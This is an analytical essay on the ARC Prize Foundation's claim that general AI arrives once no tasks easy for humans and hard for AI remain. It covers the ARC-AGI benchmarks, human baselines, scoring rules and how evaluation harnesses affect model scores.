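# The claim that general AI arrives when no tasks easy for humans and hard for AI remain

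## The claim and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of human ability, but researchers and companies disagree about what would count as one. One popular definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work, while other definitions are based on how a system learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a puzzle contest for AI systems, has proposed instead that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

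An AI system's gap is the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for that system. The gap claim is that AGI has arrived when, and only when, the gap is empty. Part of its appeal is that applying it takes people who can invent tasks and people who can try them, but no theory of the mind or list of the skills that matter. The difficulties come from ordinary words such as "easy", "hard" and "find", which the foundation's own members have used in more than one way since December 2024.

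### A puzzle of coloured squares

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. Benchmarks for the strongest systems often consist of questions at or beyond doctoral level. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, instead consists of wordless puzzles that take people about half a minute each on average. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1.

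Each task shows a few pairs of grids, each with an input and an output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The same hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw its output. A person does this in a simple grid editor. A language model usually gets the grids as arrays of digits, with one digit for each colour.

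In an invented example, the first input shows two grey bars on a black background, one of four cells at the top left and one of two cells at the bottom right. In the output, the long bar is red, the short bar is blue, and nothing else has changed. The rule could be that the larger shape turns red, or the upper one, or the one on the left. The second input has a grey pair of cells at the top left and a grey block of six at the bottom right. In its output, the pair is blue and the block is red, which rules out position but still fits size.

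The test input contains three grey shapes, of five, three and one cells. Most people would paint the largest red and the other two blue, but the rule "smallest blue, the rest red" fits both demonstrations equally well. Real tasks sometimes contain such ambiguities. ARC Prize (2025) gave them as a reason for allowing two attempts per task when it announced the second test, ARC-AGI-2.

The example requires no schooling. The solver has to see that touching cells of one colour form one object, that an object can change colour and still be the same object, and that six is more than two. Practice on other puzzles helps less than one might expect, because each task has its own rule. Two or three demonstrations are also far too few for statistical learning that needs thousands of examples.

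### Intelligence as efficiency of learning

The format follows from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) described the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three further quantities. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it meets it. Experience is the relevant information it gathers while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is the distance between the situations it learned from and those in which it has to perform. Chollet's full formula averages over possible training histories. Without that step, the contribution of a single task comes to

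generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

which Chollet weights by the value of the task and averages over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two players reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after five games and the other after five million. A test of playing strength ranks them as equals. Chollet's measure puts the first far ahead because it divides by experience, and the first player needed far less. High skill alone shows little, according to ARC Prize's page of definitions, *ARC-AGI Series*, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition of AGI for the same reason. Automating most paid work would be a useful goal, but it measures skill at particular tasks.

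An ARC puzzle is a small example of this process, in which the demonstrations are the experience and the hidden rule is the skill. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, points out that "skill acquisition" in this sense happens within a single task, so the term doesn't cover training a model over weeks or learning that continues from one task to the next.

Priors complicate the formula because if one solver brings far more relevant knowledge to a puzzle than another, their scores are a poor measure of how well either of them learns. Chollet therefore limited the puzzles to core knowledge, a term from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke for the basic notions that people have from birth or pick up very early with hardly any teaching. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, lists four of these in a conference talk: counting up to about ten,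 simple geometry, the recognition of other agents, and what he calls "objectness". Kamradt (2025), in *Measuring AGI*, explains objectness with the example of a pixel whose neighbours all move when it moves, so that a viewer sees the whole cluster as one object.

A puzzle in written English would break the rule because it would handicap a machine that hadn't been trained on a lot of text and, equally, a person who speaks only Tamil. The list has changed a little over the years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the third test, includes intuitive physics (gravity, bouncing) where Kamradt has counting. It also excludes numerals, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

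This restriction makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the puzzles cover only a small part of what people find easy. Most adults can easily fold a towel or follow a joke, and the grid puzzles test neither. The gap claim is about tasks in general, so a perfect score on a core-knowledge test could at most show that the gap has closed for one kind of task.

The 2019 paper also treats general intelligence as a spectrum, tied to a scope of tasks and a degree of efficiency. The foundation only later began to write about a day when AGI arrives.

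### From a remark about o3 to a definition

For about five years, methods that were succeeding elsewhere scored poorly on ARC. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored 0% in 2020, and its much larger successor GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. That year Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than a million dollars for open-source solutions. In December, OpenAI let the organisers test a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

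In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published on 20 December 2024, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, for two reasons. First, o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Even the expensive version left about 9% of the public puzzles unsolved, and people found these straightforward. Second, early trials suggested that the coming ARC-AGI-2 might push o3 below 30%, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. It was therefore still possible to build a test that required no expert knowledge but that machines would fail. The post concludes that people will know AGI is here when the exercise of creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible".

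This argument is modest as a claim about o3. Chollet had a new test nearly ready and some evidence that o3 would do badly on it. The closing sentence is much broader, since it covers every task anyone might create and every system anyone might build.

Less than three weeks later, on 8 January 2025, the organisers announced that the contest would grow into a permanent foundation under Kamradt. In a foreword to that announcement, *ARC Prize Foundation - a North Star for AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025), Knoop and Chollet wrote that many things remain "easy/fast for humans, but hard/slow for AI" and that future versions of the benchmark would focus on "shrinking this gap towards zero". The foreword adds speed to the earlier remark's criterion of ease and treats the gap as a quantity that can be larger or smaller. It makes shrinking the gap a goal for research but does not yet define AGI by it.

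The definition came with the launch of ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted the announcement on a blog the next day, credits its text to Kamradt. In the announcement, the foundation adapts the principle "easy for humans, hard for AI" into a "definition for measuring AGI". The definition is based on the gap between people and machines on such tasks, and when that gap reaches zero, "we will have achieved AGI". The same post adds that a system should also be efficient, because a blind search with unlimited time could eventually solve the puzzles without real intelligence.

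Kamradt repeated the criterion in public several times that year, with changes of wording that matter. In the conference talk, Kamradt argued that AGI has not arrived while people can devise "problems that humans can still do but machines cannot". This version omits the word "easy". Read literally, it includes tasks that are hard for most people, such as repairing a heart valve or proving a hard theorem. The omission is probably just loose speech, since Kamradt also said in the talk that the foundation looks at the "floor" of ability and leaves expert problems to others. But the literal version sets a much higher bar, because a machine could match everyone at the tasks that everyone finds easy and still be unable to do things that some humans can.

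Kamradt gave a fuller statement in July 2025, when the foundation released a preview of its third test. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Kamradt offered two definitions of AGI. The first, which Kamradt called "more tech-forward", is based on whether an artificial system can match the learning efficiency of a human. The second, which Kamradt called "an observational definition", is the gap claim that AGI is here when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. Kamradt added that there is no AGI as long as the foundation "or humanity in general" can still find such problems.

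The criterion measures machines against people because, according to the talk, humans are the only known example of general intelligence and so the only available standard. It excludes tasks that no human can do, which Kamradt said belong in a separate conversation about superintelligence.

By 2026 the word "gap" had a looser meaning. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, ARC Prize (2026) described a gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations, a difference between two kinds of machine. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, published in April, describes the aim of the whole series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", which new versions of the test must follow as AI improves.

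That last phrasing makes the claim a truism if the gap means the distance between today's AI and AGI, because closing that distance brings AGI by definition. The claim is informative only if one can identify the gap without already knowing what AGI is. The 2024 and 2025 wordings allow this by defining the gap in terms of tasks.

On the paper's own definition, an AGI can learn every skill that people can learn, and is just as efficient at learning it. ARC Prize's definitions page similarly describes AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The page still mentions a remaining gap between AI and people, but as something for benchmarks to highlight. A system might manage every task that is easy for humans but learn each one inefficiently, so it could close that gap without meeting either definition.

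The organisers have consistently declined to treat a pass on any single version as AGI. Chollet wrote in his o3 post that ARC-AGI is no "acid test", and Kamradt told Scientific American that the first test does not measure AGI because it stays within a narrow domain. In a later remark quoted by Willison, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". Fluid intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. The disclaimer matters more now than it did in 2024, because scores on the later versions have risen. In early September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on a test where the best systems had scored below 1% in March. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams had passed the contest's 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-2, which would mean AGI had already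 arrived if passing one version were enough.

### The claim in formal terms

Let T be the set of all tasks under consideration and let A be one particular AI system. The gap of A is

G(A) = { t in T : t is easy for humans, and t is hard for A }.

The gap claim then reads: A is AGI if and only if G(A) is empty.

In the notation, A stands for a single system. The slogans leave this point open, and the organisers usually write about "AI" at large. Kamradt's example of a narrow machine is a program that wins at chess but cannot learn English. Suppose a second program speaks English but cannot play chess. Neither task is then hard for AI as a whole, yet each program still has a gap. Enough specialists could together cover every human-easy task without any of them being general, so the claim is plausible only if the same A has to manage all the tasks.

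Second, ease for humans does not depend on A. When a stronger system replaces a weaker one, the list of human-easy tasks stays the same, and the gap changes only because fewer of those tasks, or different ones, are hard for the new system. In this harmless sense the gap is a moving target, though it stays the same for any one fixed system.

"If and only if" joins two statements, and they need separate support.

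If A is AGI, then G(A), the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for A, is empty. A single such task therefore proves that A is not AGI, and Chollet used this argument against o3. The idea is that a system that learns as well as people do should be able to learn whatever they learn easily, so a failure reveals a weakness in its learning.

*If a system A has no gap, meaning G(A) is empty, then A is AGI.* The 2019 definition suggests an argument for this direction. A developer can prepare a system for any fixed list of tasks, so success on the list may reflect that preparation. But people keep inventing tasks, and nobody can train a system on a task that does not exist yet. A system that can do all of them, including the new ones, must be learning on the spot as people do.

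Neither statement implies the other. Someone could hold that persistent failure at a simple puzzle rules out AGI, yet doubt that success at every such puzzle would establish it. Someone else could accept the second statement and reject the first, because a general intelligence might have an odd blind spot, as people do. One example is enough to apply the first statement, while applying the second requires evidence about every task that is easy for humans.

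### Three readings of an empty gap

In the formal statement, the claim depends on whether any tasks exist that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Several of the organisers' sentences are instead about people looking for such tasks. The claim can be read in at least three ways.

On the *existence reading*, A is AGI when there is no task that is easy for humans and hard for A, whether or not anyone has looked. On the *search reading*, A is AGI when nobody can find such a task. If F(A) is the part of G(A) that actual people could find with the time and means they have, the search reading replaces "G(A) is empty" with "F(A) is empty". On the *evidence reading*, a long and competent search that finds nothing is good evidence that A is AGI. This reading leaves open what AGI consists in and allows that the evidence may be misleading.

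| Date | Source | Condition | Direction | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | ARC Prize, post on o3 | creating such tasks is impossible | no gap, so AGI; the other by implication | search or existence, with a hint of evidence |
| 8 January 2025 | ARC Prize, foreword | the gap shrinks towards zero | neither; it is a goal | existence |
| 24 March 2025 | ARC Prize, launch of ARC-AGI-2 | the gap is zero; no tasks "we can find" | no gap, so AGI | existence and search together |
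| 2025 | Kamradt, talk | people can still come up with problems | a gap, so no AGI | search |
| July 2025 | Scientific American, interview | people can, or can no longer, come up with problems | both | search, leaning towards evidence |
| April 2026 | *ARC-AGI-3* paper | a residual gap remains to measure | neither | existence |

The announcement of March 2025 runs two readings together in one sentence. AGI arrives, it says, "when there are no remaining tasks, we can find that challenge AI". The comma after "tasks" is presumably a slip, but the meaning hangs on it. Stop at the comma, and the condition is that no tasks remain. Read on without it, and the condition is only that none remain within reach of the people looking. (The sentence also leaves out "easy for humans" at this point. The context supplies it, since otherwise every unsolved problem in physics would count.)

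Chollet's "simply impossible" is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean impossible in principle, because no such task exists to be created (the existence reading), or impossible in practice, because capable designers have tried and given up (the search reading). The sentence opens with "You'll know AGI is here when", which suggests a third possibility, that people would find out AGI had arrived from the designers' failure. Kamradt's word "observational" also suggests this.

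The choice of reading changes how strong each direction of the claim is. Whatever people can find must exist, so F(A) is always a subset of G(A), but F(A) can be empty when G(A) is not. The step from "no gap" to "AGI" is therefore a stronger claim on the search reading, because it draws the same conclusion from a weaker condition. The opposite step is a weaker claim on the search reading, because "an AGI leaves no gap that anyone can find" follows from "an AGI leaves no gap at all", but not the reverse. A defender who switches between the readings can therefore seem to hold the cautious version of both directions at once.

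Taken strictly as a definition, the search reading would make a machine's status as AGI depend partly on the talent of puzzle designers. A system could become AGI when the designers ran out of ideas and stop being AGI a month later when someone thought of a new task, even though the machine had not changed. Kamradt's phrase "humanity in general" reduces this problem by widening the search to everyone, but the machine's status still depends on what other people manage to think of. The existence reading avoids the problem, but it sets a condition on all possible tasks, which nobody can check one by one.

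Reading the claim as one about evidence fits best with the organisers' other writing. They already define AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as a human, so the gap claim can serve as an outside test of whether such a system has arrived. Kamradt's two definitions in the interview roughly match these roles, one describing what AGI is and the other how to recognise it, though Kamradt presented them as alternatives. On this reading, the strength of the evidence from a fruitless search would depend on how thorough the search was, and a week in which one foundation's designers found nothing would be very weak evidence.

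## Which tasks count as easy for humans

"Easy" has at least three ordinary meanings, and anyone making the gap claim has to choose one. A task may be easy because nearly everyone can do it, because some people can do it without training, or because it takes little time or effort. Tasks are often easy in one sense but not in another. Most literate adults could copy out a long novel by hand, but it would take them weeks. A person with absolute pitch can name a musical note instantly, but very few people have it.

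The standard of ease also affects when AGI arrives under this definition. Let h(t) be the share of ordinary people who succeed at a task t under stated conditions, and count t as easy when h(t) is at least a threshold q. Raising q from 20% to 90% removes tasks from the easy list, so the tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI at 90% are always a subset of those at 20%. A stricter standard therefore makes AGI arrive earlier or at the same time. A time limit for the human solvers also shortens the list.

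### Two people out of ten

ARC Prize sets a lenient standard for which puzzles count as easy for humans. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested candidate puzzles on over 400 members of the public in San Diego, according to the test's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*. About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. The organisers dropped a puzzle as too hard unless it was solved by "two people in two attempts or less", according to a post on the technical paper, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). AI systems also get two attempts.

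The first round of selection was slightly looser than that. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept a puzzle if two people had each solved at least one of its grids. In a final check, two independent testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets, which ARC Prize uses to score AI.

Games in ARC-AGI-3 had to meet a similar standard, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the minimum "easy for humans" threshold. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level the first time they saw it. The organisers tested 414 candidate games on 486 people in San Francisco and sent games that failed back to their developers for changes.

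Some arithmetic shows how much this rule lets through. If each of ten people independently has a chance p of finishing a game, the chance that at least two of them finish is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9.

The subtracted terms are the chance that nobody finishes and the chance that exactly one person does. For p = 20% they are about 11% and 27%, so a game that four in five people would fail still counts as easy about 62% of the time. At p = 10% a game passes about 26% of the time, and at 50% it almost always does. A larger panel makes a game more likely to pass. With fourteen players instead of ten, a game with p = 10% passes about 42% of the time.

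Most of the actual games are easier than these examples. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which had 10 to 54 players each. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of r11l finished it, while two of fourteen finished bp35 and two of twelve finished sp80.

The list of easy games shrinks as the threshold rises. By these figures, all 25 games count as easy if only two players have to finish, ten if at least half do, four if two-thirds do, and only r11l if nine in ten do. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores AI systems, are designed to be harder for both people and machines, so a strict threshold would probably remove most of them too.

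Completion rates understate what people can do, however. Nine of the fourteen people who played bp35 got through at least seven of its nine levels. Participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had reason to abandon a hard game and try the next one. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and staff asked people to wrap up only at 20 minutes, which suggests that many players gave up early. With more time and a different payment scheme, h(t) would be higher for the same games and people. Any threshold therefore has to be stated together with the test conditions.

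### What the average person scores

The organisers have published several average human scores for ARC-AGI-2. The launch post gave 60% for the average member of the human panel. Four months later, Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66%. The technical paper includes the 66% figure and two others.

| Average | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | the panel's average on one evaluation set | ARC Prize, launch post |
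| 62% | successful attempts as a share of all attempts, including those at puzzles that the organisers later dropped | Chollet and colleagues |
| 66% | the share of attempted puzzles that the average participant solved | Chollet and colleagues |
| 75% | the share of people who solved the average test grid in the final collection | Chollet and colleagues |

The difference between 60% and 66% probably comes from the choice of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues put puzzles that most people solved easily into a public training set, which left the evaluation sets harder than the mix that participants saw. The 60% reported at launch covers one of those evaluation sets, whereas the 66% seems to cover whatever puzzles each participant tried. Testing also continued until May 2025, two months after the launch, so the 66% may rest on more data.

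ARC-AGI-1 shows an even wider spread. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025), a much larger independent study, collected attempts from over 1,700 people on the 800 public puzzles. They averaged about 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the evaluation puzzles, the latter more than 30 points below the two solvers' scores. Calling these puzzles easy for humans could therefore mean easy for the two good solvers or for the 1,700 ordinary ones.

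People score about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, but they take longer. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize wrote that it kept "the same relative ease for humans", which is roughly true of the average scores, 64% on the first test and 60% on the second. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. (Chollet and colleagues had earlier reported 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, about half as long, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.) The median successful run through an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes.

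So the tasks have taken people longer as the machines have improved. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this for the first two versions, writing that people could solve many puzzles in the first almost at once, while every puzzle in the second takes some deliberate thought. Someone who reserves "easy" for what people do in seconds could fairly object that the later tests no longer measure the gap.

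ARC-AGI-2 results as of December 2026 show how the date general AI arrives under this claim depends on the human standard used. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87% with no internet access and limited hardware. This system passes the test if the standard is the average person's 60%, but not if it is the panel's 100%.

Neither comparison establishes whether the gap is empty, though, because the claim is about individual tasks and a score is an average. The 13% that the system missed could all be puzzles that hardly anyone solves, which a 50% threshold would exclude from the easy tasks, or could include puzzles that nine in ten people solve. Finding out would require comparing the system's failures with the human results puzzle by puzzle.

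### A panel against a single machine

The launch table for ARC-AGI-2 listed a human panel at 100% and individual AI systems at 4% or less. Critics object that this compares a group with individuals. The 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle, but they could be different people each time, so perhaps no one person scored 100%. The panel's score was also guaranteed in advance because the organisers had discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people solved. A forum user, momom2, makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3 and estimates from the paper's graphs that real average human performance is between 40% and 80%.

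Pooling makes a large difference even without discarding. Suppose that each of ten people has a 42% chance of finishing any given game, the overall rate in the public data. By the formula above, about 96% of the games will be finished by at least two of them. Pooling also raises machine scores. In the 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, according to Chollet and colleagues, the best single entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, while 49% were solved by at least one team.

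In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, one commenter proposed a thought experiment about a machine that picks a random human player for each game and repeats that player's moves. The machine would perform exactly as well as the people it copies. On the public data, it would finish about 45% of the games on average, so it would fail more than half of a set that is supposedly easy for humans. This is a problem for the part of the gap claim that says a single remaining task disproves AGI. If a task counts as easy when two people in ten can solve it, a typical person would also fail some easy tasks, and the same reasoning would deny that person general intelligence.

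In the same discussion, Chollet told critics that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or under-employed, whereas many other benchmarks use people with doctorates as their human baseline. Between two and eight of the ten players finished each game, usually five or more. The technical paper on ARC-AGI-2 supports his point about expertise. Participants' results had no clear relationship with their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, as one would expect if the puzzles do not reward specialised training.

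A bar of this kind also helps to catch faulty puzzles, because a designer can easily write one that makes sense only to its author. One solver might have guessed the answer, but if two people solve it independently, it is unlikely that the task is broken or that success was a fluke. The rule also fits the organisers' definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. If a fifth of untrained adults can work out an unfamiliar game in ten minutes and a machine cannot, the machine lacks an ability that some humans have, even if most humans lack it too.

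This defence is convincing evidence that people can do the tasks, but it does not justify calling them "easy". The organisers could accurately describe the gap as the set of tasks that some untrained people can do and AI cannot. This would also make clear that a machine has to match the better solvers on each task, which is more than most individuals could manage. Or they could keep the word "easy", raise the threshold to something like 80%, and accept that fewer of their tasks would qualify. They could also compare a system with the median participant over a whole test, though that would replace the claim about a gap with a claim about averages.

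The dispute now matters much less in practice for ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% under the more favourable of two testing arrangements, and a system that finishes practically every game passes at any threshold. The threshold will matter again for the next test, while scores are still climbing.

### Laundry, moods, jokes and jobs

All of this concerns tasks that ARC Prize chose to build, whereas the gap claim covers any task that people find easy. The games in ARC-AGI-3 use no language, and they don't test quick reflexes because they wait for the player's next move. They could not include speaking English, driving a car or riding a bike, which are the examples Kamradt used to explain human learning to Scientific American.

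Folding laundry is easy in every sense. Nearly every adult can do it, it takes a few minutes, and people do it while watching television. The usual argument for leaving it out is that it tests the body as well as the mind. A person with paralysed hands can't fold a towel, and nobody doubts that person's intelligence because of it. But an experiment can separate body from mind by having a person operate a robot's arms by remote control. If the person can fold the towel with those arms and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the failure lies in the control or the learning.

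Chollet knows that AI lags behind humans at physical tasks. When a commenter in the Hacker News discussion complained that people had the advantage of eyesight, Chollet jokingly offered to restrict the test to robots that came to the test centre and used the keyboard and screen. Chollet added that this would be "several orders of magnitude harder" for the AI of early 2026.

Counting physical tasks would make it much easier to show that a system is not AGI under the gap claim. Nobody would have to invent a new puzzle. It would be enough to point to a household chore that people find easy and the system cannot learn, even with hardware that a person could use to do the chore.

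Reading a friend's mood raises a different difficulty. Most people can tell from a few words on the phone that a close friend is upset. Ten strangers listening to the same call might notice nothing, so the task would fail the two-in-ten rule even though nearly everyone can do it for their own friends. The ease comes from years of acquaintance. A fair version of the task would have to specify that experience, for example by asking whether a system can read the mood of someone it has dealt with every day for a year. (Questions that only someone who has lived a human life could answer are an extreme case of the same difficulty.)

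Jokes also depend on shared background. A pun in Basque may be obvious to almost every adult who speaks the language, but fewer than one person in a thousand speaks it. Across all of humanity, h(t) is close to zero for this pun and for nearly every other pun, although people everywhere understand jokes in their own language. The threshold has to apply to people who share the relevant background, and the machine must likewise have had enough exposure to Basque. ARC Prize avoids the problem by restricting its tests to core knowledge, so a system could pass them all and still miss jokes that are obvious to Basque speakers.

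Learning a job over a month is the hardest case to exclude from the easy tasks. Most adults with no experience can learn to wait tables or run a shop's till in four weeks. This takes time and effort, and one could argue that the month is special training, which an easy task should not require, but the training is part of the task if the task is to start untrained and be competent by the end of the month. Learning a job is also close to what the organisers mean by AGI, which they define as the ability to acquire skills as efficiently as people do. ARC-AGI-3 cuts off each human attempt at 30 minutes, while a month of full-time work is about 160 hours, more than 300 times as long.

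Cost is one obstacle to testing such tasks. ARC Prize paid participants at least $115 for 90 minutes, or roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A panel of ten therefore cost about $130 per game. At the same hourly rate, having ten people spend a month learning a job would cost more than $120,000 per task. A non-profit that needs over a hundred tasks would naturally choose short puzzles, for reasons that have little to do with which human abilities matter most.

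A defender of the gap claim can exclude any of these cases by narrowing T, the set of tasks under consideration, for example to short tasks on a screen that need no particular language. Any task in the narrower gap is also in the full one, so a system that fails a screen puzzle still fails at something people can do. The argument from a remaining task to the absence of AGI is therefore just as strict, though fewer tasks can support it. The argument from an empty gap to the arrival of AGI becomes much weaker, because a system that can do all the screen tasks might still be unable to fold a towel or learn a job.

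## When a task counts as hard for AI

A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its moves. While developing its third test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses that would help language models play the games. The benefit varied widely between games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the Duke harness. The model and the game were the same in both TR87 runs, so whether TR87 is hard for Opus 4.6 depends on the harness.

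Whether a task counts as hard also depends on the limits on the system's moves, money or time, and on what score counts as failure. A fuller definition is that a task is hard for a system if the system scores below a stated pass mark with a stated harness and stated limits. Changing any of these can move a task into or out of the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, even if the model stays the same.

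### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels that the player must finish in order, without instructions. ARC Prize compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who finished that level (or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even). Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

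If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the system's number of moves, the level score is

min(1.15, h ÷ a)².

The cap of 1.15 limits the effect of flukes. If people need 20 moves and a system finds a loophole that takes two, the uncapped ratio of 10 would outweigh the rest of the game. Squaring the ratio penalises extra moves, so a system that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25% for the level instead of 50%. An unfinished level scores zero. The maximum level score is 1.15², or about 132%, although the paper's prose gives it as 115%.

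Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, so the last level of a five-level game contributes a third of the game's score. Here is an invented game:

| Level | Human moves | AI moves | Ratio | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25, capped at 1.15 | 132% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 56% | 3 |
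| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | none | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is about 40%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%, so speed on the early levels does not make up for missing the last one. The overall score is the unweighted average across all games.

A low score can mean that a system fails at some tasks, or only that it is less efficient than humans. A system that finishes every level of every game with 1.26 times the human number of moves scores about 63%, because 1 ÷ 1.26² is 0.63. Another system could get the same score by matching the human number of moves in 63% of the games and not finishing a single level of the others.

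In the paper's example of inefficiency, an AI system takes 100 moves on a level that takes people 10, which earns (10/100)², or 1%. In practice the system would get zero, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run at five times the human baseline, in this case after 50 moves. The paper calls the effect of this limit negligible because such a slow level would have earned less than 4% anyway, but stopping the run also prevents the system from attempting later levels. Suppose a system would need six times the human moves on level 2 of a five-level game and would play the other four levels at the human pace. Without the limit it would score 87%, and with the limit it scores 6.7%. Some of the zeros in the results may therefore come from systems that were slow at first but would have completed the later levels.

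Ordinary people don't score 100% by this measure either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That average includes testers who failed to finish a level, whom the baseline leaves out. If any score below 100% meant the test was hard for the player, the test would be hard for most people who took it.

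Scores very close to 100% are easier to interpret. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of model scores, gives 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 family in September 2026. The private set used for such tests has 55 games, so the missing 0.05 points are less than 3% of one game's score. Failing to finish even the last level of a nine-level game would have lowered that game's score by 20%. The system must therefore have finished every level of every game and lost the missing points through excess moves.

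A system can score 100% on a game even if it is less efficient than humans on one of the levels. For example, if it earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take about 1.7 times as many moves as humans on the fifth.

### Two harnesses and two scores

The 99.95% came from one of two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features of the developer's own service. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the record grows too long, summarizes the older part (compaction).

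| Model | Results dated | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% or 79% | 97.7%, probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard harness at 81.2% in an account of the contest results published in December, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79%. The difference may come from different reasoning settings or a later retest. Either score would put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on this harness.

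The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's dated list, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and does not name the harness. For the other three models in the table, the listed score matches the adapter result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, the listed score is 7.78%, which comes from the standard harness. Anyone reading down the column could conclude that OpenAI's models went from 8% to nearly 100% in two months. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reported that many outlets made this comparison in September, including the one that published Constantin's article. On the standard harness alone, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

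The amount of reasoning before each move affected GPT-6 Astra's score much more on the standard harness than with the adapter. ARC Prize tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium effort upwards, and Constantin reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. So a model that can keep its earlier conclusions seems to need little new reasoning at each move. Some models have a score at only one effort level. Claude Opus 5, which held the record in July at 30.2%, was tested only at high effort because ARC Prize had little time before publication, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

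Runs at higher effort also cost less. The medium-effort run on the standard harness cost $48,090 and the maximum-effort run cost $26,098, because a model that plans better needs fewer moves and each move requires another call to the model. By September GPT-6 Astra had matched human efficiency in moves, but the best adapter run still cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for a human tester.

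ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably describes the adapter runs, since a system that did that well on 96% of all levels would score over 90%.

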